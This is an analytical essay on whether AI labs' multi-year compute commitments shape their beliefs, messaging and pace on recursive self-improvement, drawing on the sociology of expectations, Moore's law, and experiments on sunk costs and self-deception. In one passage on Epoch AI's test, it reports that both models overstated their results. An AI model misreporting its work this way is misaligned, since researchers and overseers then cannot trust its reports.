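# How capital commitments shape AI labs' beliefs and strategies about recursive self-improvement

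## What the commitments are and what is being asked

A handful of companies, known as labs, train the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Data centres take years to plan and build, so labs promise money for them long before they can use them. These promises are called capital commitments. They are binding or strongly expected obligations to pay for infrastructure over several years, such as purchase contracts, leases or debt. Labs have so far signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars in total.

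The same labs say that AI may soon do AI research itself. Such a system would help build a better one, which would be better at the research, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A lab that expects RSI has an obvious reason to buy compute, but having already bought it also gives a lab a reason to expect RSI, or at least to talk as if it did, because few other prospects would make the purchase look as sound. The question is which way the influence runs, and how strong it is.

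The idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is much older than the spending. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of lab researchers and policy experts, quotes the passage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. The contracts therefore did not create the idea, but they could have changed how soon labs think RSI will come, how sure they sound about it, and what they do to bring it on.

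### From research assistant to closed loop

People use the term RSI in different ways. In a note for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some speakers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no people at all. RSI has already happened by the loosest of these standards but not by the strictest, so a lab can make a true claim about it that an investor takes to mean much more. The stricter sense is the one that would matter for the capital commitments. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a workable test for it, which requires that each system help to produce a successor that is better at producing the next, and that the gains continue through later generations.

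The labs are well into the first of three stages, the one in which AI assists researchers who still decide what to study. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, but the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

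An automated AI researcher would do more, carrying out whole research projects with little or no human direction. OpenAI aims to build one by March 2028. There is mixed evidence about how close such a system is. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

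*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a harder test. Owen and Bye gave two leading models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. The better model achieved 15% of the paper's gains, and both models overstated their results. Owen and Bye concluded in October that AI was far from automating AI research, but added that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

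At the last stage, which nobody has reached, AI designs and builds its own successor. The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes people as still setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. But people are doing less of the work. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee as saying that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments as people direct. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

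The best outside measurement comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 reviewing Anthropic's performance data, staffing and compute figures, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure was 1.4 times with other labs' models included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Readers also have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

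### Why automated research needs chips

An automated researcher is a program that occupies chips whenever it runs. Testing its ideas usually means training a model, which takes more chips. Even before automation, experiments used more compute than the final training runs of products, which Epoch AI estimated took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Compute for the AI researchers themselves is now catching up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

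How much this limits RSI depends on whether research labour can substitute for experiments. Suppose research output is the square root of labour times experiment compute. Four times the labour with the same chips then gives twice the output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses such a rule to argue that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold to double the company's overall progress. If instead every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, labour beyond what the chips can serve adds nothing. And if researchers can learn the same things from smaller or fewer experiments, chips hardly matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four labs from 2014 to 2024 to try to find out which case holds. A later paper that Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote describes the results as inconclusive.

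That later paper, by nine economists, works out what it would take for AI progress to feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term RSI in their mathematics and look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or compute. The yardstick is algorithmic efficiency: the less training compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability, the higher its efficiency. The condition is a product of three terms:

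return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. At that value, ideas get harder to find in proportion to progress, so a lab whose efficiency has risen by 15% needs about 15% more effort to keep improving at the same rate. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that pools the results of many tests, and they estimate the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5. One more point on the index therefore takes roughly 15% more efficiency. Whether progress accelerates then depends on the middle term, which is how much a more capable model raises research effort. If a model that scores one point higher raises effort by more than 15%, the added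 effort more than offsets the extra difficulty, and progress accelerates. If it raises effort by less, the boost from AI fades unless the lab adds people or chips.

So far, each one-point rise in model score has come with a productivity gain of roughly 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff estimate that their productivity rose fourfold over that range. At 15% a point, it would have risen about ninefold. The staff's estimate is probably too high, but the gain per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. Cotra writes that by November, Anthropic's staff were informally estimating a speed-up of about twelvefold, but that figure can't be converted into a gain per point without the scores of the internal models behind it. METR's finding doesn't settle the matter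 either, because a lab can double its pace once and then stay there or slow down again.

Scarce compute affects the middle term. When better models produce more ideas than the lab can test, each further point of capability adds less to research, and the figure falls below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues review evidence that better algorithms have helped most in very large training runs, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips might also discover methods it could not use. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, who takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion very seriously, told Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* that limited compute was the strongest objection to that prospect.

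More chips would loosen both brakes. Better models bring a lab more revenue or investment, which it can spend on compute to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues observe that labs fund most of their spending with investment based on expectations, rather than with current revenue. If investors expect RSI, they pay for the chips it would need, which makes RSI a little more likely.

### Three claims and their rivals

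It is therefore unsurprising that the labs with the biggest plans for compute are also the ones that talk about automated research. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, pointed out that huge new data centres would come into use just as automated researchers did. That timing is consistent with almost any causal explanation, so the explanations need to be compared on their other predictions.

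One claim is that commitments change what people in labs believe. Someone who has staked a company on recursive self-improvement may come to think it more likely than the evidence warrants. If so, private forecasts within a lab should rise after it signs a commitment, and by more than the forecasts of outsiders who have seen the same results. Reactions to bad news would be an even better test. After a disappointing model, people with data centres to pay for should lower their forecasts less than people with no such commitments.

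A different claim is that commitments change what labs advertise. This could happen without changing what anyone at the lab believes. If it did, there would be a gap between what a lab tells investors and what its researchers tell each other, and the gap would be widest when the lab is raising money. Timing alone is weak evidence. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, published its essay on RSI just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic also had new results to report that spring, and the essay called for the option of an industry-wide pause, which would be unusual in promotional material.

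The remaining claim concerns speed. A lab with fixed payments falling due may press ahead with automating research whatever its staff believe, because it cannot afford a slow year. Competition makes this claim hard to test. Toner and colleagues expect rivalry alone to drive labs to automate their work as fast as they can, so isolating the effect of the payments requires comparing labs that face the same rivals but owe different amounts, or following one lab as its payments grow. The payments could even slow automation, since a lab short of cash may rent its chips to customers and leave fewer for research.

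In three other explanations, the commitments do not shape labs' beliefs. The simplest is that labs believed first and spent because of it. If so, dated statements should show that a lab's forecasts were as bold before it signed the contracts as after, and the boldest labs should have bought the most. New orders should also shrink soon after a lab loses confidence. If spending sustains belief instead, confidence should last as long as the lab has payments to make. Even if belief came first, the commitments could still matter, since people can buy because they believe and then find it harder to stop believing.

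Or technical progress may have caused both, by making RSI look nearer and compute look more valuable. If so, people with no data centres to pay for should also have changed their minds, and some have. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about runaway AI research, had pushed their dates back during 2025. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that by November 2026 they had brought them forward to 2027 and 2028, mainly because of METR's finding. They have no chips to pay for, though their reputation is tied to the date in their title. The larger problem is that outsiders learn most of what they know about automated research from the labs, so their agreement is not fully independent.

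The last alternative explanation is selection, meaning that people who already believed in recursive self-improvement founded the labs, took jobs there and invested in them, and the contracts didn't change anyone's mind. Toner and colleagues give some reason to take this seriously. The experts at their workshop with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid automation and the other an early plateau, and the camps started from such different assumptions that new data might not bring them together. If the first camp goes to work at labs and the second stays in universities, labs will be staffed by believers whether or not contracts affect beliefs. Researchers could test for selection by following the same people over time. If selection is the explanation, their views should be much the same before they join a lab, after it signs its contracts and after they leave. Comparing labs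 with universities wouldn't test this, because their views would differ under either explanation.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the loop through investors' expectations would connect them. The useful comparison is with people who know as much as the labs do but have smaller financial commitments. Such people are rare because the companies with the largest commitments also hold the best evidence on automated research.

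## What the sociology of expectations predicts

The best-informed people are mostly also the most committed, so it helps to know in advance what signs of commitment to expect. The most developed theory of this comes from the sociology of expectations, the study of how claims about a technology's future affect money, work and rules in the present. The sociologists who built the theory studied industrial filters, high-definition television and organ transplants from animals, so they didn't design it to fit AI.

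Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, followed engineers around in the early 1990s and found that many of them had started with a field that other people called promising, and with the worry that they would fall behind if they stayed out of it. This made him doubt the common-sense picture, in which engineers meet a problem, look for a solution, and use forecasts to fill the gaps in what they know. The sociology of expectations began by reversing that picture. The central claim of the theory in *Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993) is that promises turn into requirements.

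### How a promise becomes a duty

Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip worked out the steps in a study of membrane technology, which uses thin films to filter liquids and gases. The process starts when someone says that an option is promising. At that point, "membrane technology" was little more than a name for a field people hoped to have. But the claim doesn't need much support, because most listeners already accept that some technology will bring progress and only want to know which. The claim is more likely to succeed if it answers a problem people think is urgent and if the person making it has been right before.

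Funders then pay for projects based on the claim, and colleagues take an interest. A funded project has to deliver something, so someone writes down what the filter should do and by when. The original hope is now a specification with a deadline, and missing it counts as a failure.

Rivals also watch each other. The engineers van Lente met wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan's government was funding and how far the Californian companies had got. Each took the others' activity as evidence that the field was real and joined in, which gave the others more evidence. One interviewee even counted the sociologists' visit as evidence, reasoning that if a university was already writing the history of membrane technology, the technology must be worth taking seriously.

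By now, working on membranes has gone from an option to a duty. Nobody has to argue for it, and a firm that doesn't do it has to explain why. If another country pulls ahead, people ask which engineers weren't paying attention. Any success in meeting the requirements supports a larger promise, and the cycle starts again.

The story of the AI labs is easy to tell this way. They say that AI may soon automate AI research, investors pay for chips, OpenAI sets March 2028 as the date for its automated AI researcher, and its rivals feel they can't stay out. Capital commitments would make the requirement much harder to relax than it was in the membrane case, where a research manager could quietly move a milestone, because the labs owe rent on their data centres whatever their experiments show.

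But the contracts oblige a lab to pay, not to automate research. The money could come from chatbot subscriptions, coding tools, or renting the chips to someone else. These commitments oblige a lab to pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if its other income can't cover the bill, or if investors funded it on the understanding that it would pursue RSI. Van Lente and Rip's theory doesn't identify which labs are in that position, but the labs' accounts and contracts might.

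The theory does suggest why a promise as large as RSI could survive a lot of bad news. Van Lente noticed that specific promises rest on broader ones. The promise of a particular new material rests on the promise of membranes, which rests on the general belief in progress. In the same way, a better coding assistant is supposed to lead to an automated AI researcher, and that to RSI. When the assistant disappoints, a lab can blame the assistant and keep the larger promise. Good news about the assistant more easily strengthens belief in the larger promise. For example, the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is often read as a sign that RSI is near, although writing code for people who decide what to study belongs to the earliest stage.

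Big promises don't always bring in money. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, describes how policymakers liked the technology's broad promise while firms held back from concrete projects. Nobody had said what customers would eventually want, so everyone waited for everyone else. AI labs may have avoided this standoff because customers already pay for their models. Long contracts would also help, since a chip supplier with a signed order no longer has to guess at demand. If so, the contracts may have changed suppliers' expectations more than those of the labs that signed them.

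### When belief is enough

Robert Merton, an American sociologist, described the extreme case in 1948. Depositors at a sound bank hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. The rumour was false when it started and became true because people acted on it. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The broader term is performativity. A claim is performative if it helps to bring about or prevent what it describes. For example, a lab that warns of the dangers of RSI might prompt a law that delays it. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, put performativity at the centre of the new field. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises their interest as how promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

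How much belief in a promise raises the chance of it coming true depends on what is promised. RSI falls somewhere between a bank failure, which depositors' beliefs alone can cause, and the date of an eclipse, which beliefs can't affect. Investors who believe in RSI can fund more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues describe how investment based on expectations could speed up AI progress. But belief has no effect on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If they get harder to find too quickly, the extra chips will speed up progress for a few years without leading to a takeoff.

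Suppose, using invented numbers, that an automated AI researcher has a 10% chance of arriving this decade without heavy investment and a 40% chance with it, and that investors need a 30% chance to break even. Each investor is then right to do whatever they expect the others to do. Either expectation comes true if all of them share it, so their expectations of each other determine whether the investment happens. If heavy investment raised the chance only from 5% to 15%, it would be a bad bet even if every investor expected the others to invest. And even in the first case, investing can be the right decision although there is a 60% chance that the researcher won't arrive this decade.

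In practice nobody can calculate the odds. Jens Beckert, a German economic sociologist, argued in his 2016 book on imagined futures that people in this position act on "fictional expectations", meaning that they settle on a story about the future and behave as if it were going to happen. A forecast of a lab's revenue in 2030 is fictional in Beckert's sense even if it turns out to be exactly right, because the investors who relied on it had no way of working out how likely it was. They relied on it because they found it credible and thought that others would too.

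A story about the future can also raise asset prices without coming true. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) cites Beckert's example of the dot-com boom, when academics, consultants and journalists helped push up asset prices by spreading the idea of a "new economy". Many of the companies never made the profits that would have justified those prices. Talk of RSI could likewise raise a lab's valuation without bringing RSI any closer, and an investor who plans to sell early might not mind.

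### Who doubts and who is sure

People's uncertainty about a technology also varies with their distance from the work on it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this in a study of nuclear missile guidance. *The Certainty Trough* (1998) is named for the pattern, in which uncertainty is high among the people closest to the work and furthest from it, and low among those in between. The people who make the technology are uncertain because they have seen the failed tests and know how many results rest on judgement. Opponents, and people committed to a rival technology, distrust the whole enterprise. The users and sponsors in between, who believe in the programme and see mostly its finished products, are the most confident.

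Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, looked for the pattern in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They interviewed people in research, policy and surgery, ran focus groups with members of the public, and read documents going back two decades or more. As the pattern predicts, people closest to the laboratory tended to be more doubtful. They were also quicker to generalise, expecting stem cells to disappoint as xenotransplantation had. People further away were more inclined to see xenotransplantation as a failure and stem cells as different. The set of interviews was small, and Brown and Michael used it more to illustrate a model than to test one.

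Brown and Michael also had to amend MacKenzie's curve, because some scientists who were full of doubt as researchers made strong public claims when raising money. They attribute this to the scientist's two roles, which are to produce knowledge as a researcher and to use it to attract investors as an entrepreneur. A scientist can do both without lying. Brown and Michael do see a problem with the incentives, however, because a rising share price rewards the entrepreneur at once, while investors and patients bear most of the harm if the technology fails years later. Many of the British AI specialists Galanos interviewed for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) admitted to slightly exaggerating their promises to win funding.

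AI researchers also complicate the curve because they both build and use the models. Training models shows them how models fail, which should make them doubtful, but they spend all day using models to write code and run experiments, which should make them confident. Anthropic's research staff seem closer to the confident users, since the company thought they had overestimated how much the models sped up their work when it polled them in March 2026. The poll covered present output rather than the future, so it is weak evidence of their views on RSI. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the people closest to the models are the sceptics.

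### What made Moore's law come true

Moore's law is the best-known case of an industry living up to its own forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, taking the number from about 50 to about 65,000. In 1975 he changed the predicted rate to a doubling every two years. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls the law "as much a sustaining ideology as an engineering insight" and describes almost 40 years of doublings, every 18 to 24 months, in which Moore's prediction became indistinguishable from the pace the industry set itself.

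Moore's law was useful as a forecast because no firm could make a better chip alone. A new generation needed new machines for printing circuits, new materials, new design software and a new factory, which came from different companies and took years to develop. A toolmaker that finished early had no one to sell to, and one that finished late missed the generation, so it helped that Moore's law gave them all the same date. From the early 1990s the American industry kept a roadmap of what each part of the process would have to achieve by which year. An international version followed at the end of the decade, in which the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet were printed in red so that researchers could see where to work. The roadmaps are an unusually literal example of van Lente and Rip's cycle, because they turned the promise into a published table of requirements.

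A shared date would have achieved little if shrinking transistors hadn't worked so well. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that a smaller transistor could run faster, and at a lower voltage, without the chip getting hotter. For 30 years each generation was therefore better in almost every way that customers cared about. Sales of one generation paid for the next, so nobody had to finance decades of losses in the hope of a payoff. It was also hard for a company to exaggerate its progress, since a rival could count the transistors.

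Moore's forecast seems to have helped companies coordinate progress that was possible anyway. The doubling had been going on since about 1959, so Moore didn't start it, and the industry's faith in it couldn't keep it going when the physics changed. The gains in power and speed from shrinking faded in the mid-2000s, Intel was years late with the generation it called 10 nanometres, and the industry ended its series of roadmaps in 2016. Companies probably moved faster because of the forecast, but there is no chip industry without a Moore's law to compare them with.

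This forecast is also a poor guide to forecasts in general. MIT Technology Review treats it as a magnificent exception and finds that innovators are usually bad at managing expectations. Forecasts also drew enormous sums into railways in the 1840s and fibre networks in the 1990s, and many investors lost their money.

Forecasts of RSI have some of the advantages Moore's law had. Labs, chipmakers and power companies all have to build for the same years, so a common forecast is useful to them, and labs already earn revenue from the models they build along the way. But RSI has no measure like the transistor count. People don't agree on what RSI means, and much of the evidence on progress towards it is confidential. AI's closest equivalent to Dennard's result is its scaling laws, which describe how steadily a model's errors in predicting text fall as training compute grows. They don't predict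 how much research the model will be able to do, so a lab that can build a data centre on schedule has no equally reliable timetable for the progress it will make there.

### What studies of AI have found

Several scholars have recently applied these ideas to AI. None of them measures whether promises brought in money or whether money changed anyone's beliefs.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is a theoretical paper that draws on statements and documents from people leading the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" to describe promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. No one can check these promises in the present, so attention and investment continue, whereas ordinary hype is short-lived because people can see whether the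 product arrives. Promoters can also rename a vague promise and revive it after a disappointment. Insulin, by contrast, was so narrowly defined that a failed promise would have been hard to disguise.

The description fits much of what people say about life after RSI, but not OpenAI's automated AI researcher, which has a target date of March 2028. People will be able to check then whether it exists, provided OpenAI still means the same thing by the term. The paper can't show that the labs' promises are inflated, because it assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. Someone who began with the opposite assumption could read the same statements as sensible planning.

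Barkett examines less material with a more explicit method, a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Although Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and confident in tone, and Amodei's is ten times longer and full of qualifications, Barkett finds the same rhetorical moves in both. Each man says he is not a prophet but goes on to prophesy, presents AGI as the next step in history, and admits to risks within a story that ends well. Both give the impression that firms like theirs are indispensable. Because the two companies compete and have good reason to sound different, Barkett concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from the position they are in.

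That is a reasonable guess, but two essays are weak evidence for it. The companies aren't independent cases, since Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI before leaving to co-found Anthropic. Barkett grants that imitation and shared market pressure may explain part of the likeness, and that the method can't show whether readers were persuaded. A comparison would help, perhaps with essays by AI scientists who have no company to finance. Both essays also came out before the labs signed their largest contracts, so those contracts didn't shape them. If anything, the essays are a baseline for comparison with what Altman and Amodei wrote later.

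Two papers from 2026 extend the discussion to data centres. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capable models possible, capable models may or may not raise productivity, and expectations of productivity influence further finance. Herrera's main worry is that these links move at different speeds, for example when investment grows faster than the gains it was supposed to produce. Herrera acknowledges that the framework has no dataset behind it. According to the framework, the loop would break when investors stop accepting expected productivity in place of actual productivity.

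Vertesi and colleagues focus more on power. Drawing on earlier scholarship, they argue that AI companies and their financiers are building a network of chips, energy, cloud services and cross-investments, and that its physical scale makes it hard to undo. On this view, a lab's own beliefs matter less than one might think, because so many other firms depend on the same plan. Vertesi and colleagues also argue that debates about what AI is, whether it is inevitable and how to make it safe are decoys that draw attention away from the network, and that even critics who join these debates help strengthen it. This part of the argument is hard to test, because if praise and criticism both strengthen the network, it's not clear what sort of debate could count as evidence against the claim.

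### What would count against the theory

The sociology of expectations offers no way to tell a true promise from a false one, and its practitioners deliberately describe promises that succeeded and promises that failed in the same terms. Van Lente used high-definition television to illustrate a worldwide technology race. Japan and Europe each invested heavily in an analogue system, but Europe abandoned its system in 1993, and digital television later replaced Japan's. The promise of sharper pictures was sound, yet the race led both to build the wrong system. So even if the labs' behaviour matched the promise-requirement cycle perfectly, that would not show whether RSI is near, and sceptics could not use it to show that RSI is all hype.

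A worse problem is that the theory can explain too much. It can explain RSI's arrival as a self-fulfilling promise and its failure to arrive as hype. It can also attribute a researcher's doubt to being close to the work and a researcher's confidence to speaking as an entrepreneur. The theory is useful as evidence only if it predicts who will believe what, and when. There are at least three ways to derive such predictions from it.

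One prediction concerns people's distance from the work. Suppose everyone were asked in the same month how likely an automated AI researcher is by March 2028. If the certainty trough holds, executives, finance staff and investors will be surer of it than the researchers running the experiments, and those researchers will sound surer in front of investors than among colleagues. If technical progress is driving belief instead, the researchers should have become confident before the financiers did. If labs are simply full of people who believed from the start, a person's job should make little difference. Finding that researchers were privately more confident than their investors would be strong evidence against the certainty trough.

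Missed targets also test the theory. Once a promise has become a requirement, a lab that misses a milestone should set a new date, redefine the goal or spend more, whereas before it signed the contracts it might have scaled down its plans. It would count against the theory if labs with huge payments ahead of them cut back on automating research soon after bad results, or delayed it for long over safety. A delay of a few weeks, with every order still in place, would be very weak evidence.

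Finally, if labs talk about RSI because they have payments to meet, the boldest claims should come from labs whose commitments most exceed what they earn from ordinary products, and the claims should grow bolder as the gap widens. Google is a useful comparison because it can pay for data centres out of its advertising profits. If Google DeepMind makes equally bold claims about automated research, the need to meet payments is probably not the reason for them.

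## Experiments and models on how investment changes belief

The sociology of expectations deals with what happens between people, and it explains less about how signing a data centre contract affects the signer's judgement. Some psychologists and economists have studied this through escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a course of action because one has already invested in it, despite bad news. Others have studied motivated belief, which is belief held partly because it is useful or comforting, beyond what the evidence supports. Either can occur without the other. For example, a manager may keep funding a project they privately expect to fail. Researchers have much more evidence about spending than about belief.

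### Throwing good money after bad

Barry Staw, an American organisational psychologist, ran the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment in 1976. He gave 240 business students a case about an invented company with falling profits. Half of them chose which of its two divisions should get $10 million of research money, and the other half read that someone else had already chosen. Staw then told each student, at random, that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen the division themselves and were told it had done badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million on average.

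Staw's experiment hasn't replicated well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) repeated it with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants instead put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers fixed their methods in advance, found partial support for Staw's result.

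Another problem is that Staw's result may be a selection effect. Students who chose a division presumably liked it, whereas those who inherited the choice included some who would have chosen differently. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argue in *Preference-based escalation* that this difference in preferences explains why people stick longer to choices they made themselves. If they are right, a lab executive who keeps buying chips after a disappointing model may likewise be acting on a belief they held before the first purchase.

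Evidence for escalation extends beyond Staw's experiment. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people who have already spent money or time on a project are more likely to continue with it. Most such studies involve a single decision about an imaginary project, so they show that the tendency is common but not how it plays out over years of real decisions.

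Banks offer a more realistic test. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers had changed. We would expect this if managers were reluctant to give up on loans they had approved. But a new manager also has a selfish reason to write off bad loans quickly, since the losses will count against the previous manager. The old managers might also have known the loans were bad and hidden it, in which case the study is evidence about what managers reported rather than what they believed.

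The evidence from professional basketball is disputed. American teams take turns to pick new players, and early picks cost more. In 1995 Staw and Ha Hoang reported that teams gave early picks more playing time, and kept them longer, than their performance justified. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber re-analysed the data with better controls and found a weaker effect. In 2015 Michael Leeds and colleagues compared players picked just before and just after important cut-offs in the draft, and found that the earlier ones got no extra playing time. An early pick is also a sign of talent that a player's statistics may not show yet, so patience with a struggling early pick can be sensible. Similarly, a lab that keeps building after a weak result may know something that outsiders don't.

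### Whether belief follows the money

Only a few experiments have measured belief and spending together. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), past spending changed decisions much more than forecasts. Students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. If the company had already spent $10 million and the plane was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to finish it. If the company hadn't started, only 10 of 60 chose to spend $1 million on the idea. Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The estimate was 41% among those told the company had already spent the money and 34% among those told it hadn't.

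In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel (2000) tested whether the higher forecast caused the extra spending. They told some students that the company's marketing department, which had a good record, put the chance of success at 34%. This kept the students' forecasts almost equal whether or not the company had already spent money, but it hardly changed their decisions. When money had been spent, 26 of 37 chose to finish the plane, while only 11 of 38 chose to start it when none had been. The sunk cost effect can evidently occur without an inflated forecast.

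In a second experiment, students who forecast the plane's chances of success after deciding whether to fund it gave an average of 57%, compared with 50% for those who made the forecast first. Arkes and Hutzel concluded that people became more optimistic to justify a decision they had already made. That is plausible, but their data support it less well than they suggest. If people were justifying their decisions, forecasts should have risen only among those who chose to invest, but the rise did not differ significantly between those who invested and those who refused. A larger past investment also did not make students more optimistic about a plane that received the rest of the money. They gave it a 69% chance when 10% of the money had already been spent and 68% when 90% had.

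If belief does follow spending, correcting a forecast may not change the decision to spend. Arkes and Hutzel give the example of the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, an expensive canal that was supposed to carry coal. In 1981 Senator Charles Percy told the US Senate that no coal company had shown interest in using it, and the Senate voted to keep funding it anyway. Similarly, a lab's executives might keep building data centres for some other reason even if a critic persuaded them that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was decades away.

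Other studies are better evidence that money changes belief, although they concern what people stand to gain rather than what they have already spent. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) reviews several of them. In an experiment by Guy Mayraz, people who would profit from a high price predicted higher prices than people who would profit from a low one, even though both groups were also paid for accuracy. Mayraz assigned the roles, so selection can't explain the difference.

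Outside the laboratory, Cheng and colleagues studied when people who worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning home loans into tradable investments, bought and sold their own homes around the crash of 2008. Managers in the business were more likely to buy a house at the top of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell when prices fell. These managers were risking their own money, so they probably weren't just repeating a sales pitch. They also knew more about mortgages than most people, which suggests that a lab's inside knowledge may not protect it from wishful thinking. Still, people who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to enter the business.

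### Persuading others and persuading oneself

A lab's leaders also have to convince investors, suppliers and recruits that their plans make sense. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive others more easily if they have deceived themselves first, because they then show no signs of lying. If he is right, leaders could come to believe in their plans by promoting them.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) tested whether people become more confident in themselves when they expect to persuade someone else. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer, face to face, that they had come in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, under a payment rule that rewarded honest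 answers. The true average was 50%, since two of the four people in each group were in the top two. Estimates averaged 57.8% among people who expected no interview and 62.0% among those who expected one. The difference barely reached statistical significance, but a repeat with 400 people found a slightly larger one, of about five points.

The extra confidence also made participants more persuasive. After the first estimate, each participant saw a coloured ball that gave a hint about their result, which was right three times out of four. Because the errors were random, the experimenters could compare people with equal results who had become more or less confident by luck. Each extra point of confidence raised interviewers' estimates of a person's chances by about 0.2 to 0.3 points. Part of the effect remained after allowing for what people said in the interview, which suggests that manner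 mattered as well as words. People who were preparing to persuade started out more confident than the others but adjusted to the hints in much the same way, with no sign that they took less notice of bad ones.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found more bias in how people look for information. Their participants also overrated themselves when they expected to persuade others, and when they could choose their feedback, they chose feedback that was more likely to be good news. At a lab, bias in looking for information may matter more than bias in reacting to test results, because labs choose which experiments to run and which benchmarks to watch. A team could interpret every result fairly and still be too optimistic if it mostly ran tests it expected its models to pass.

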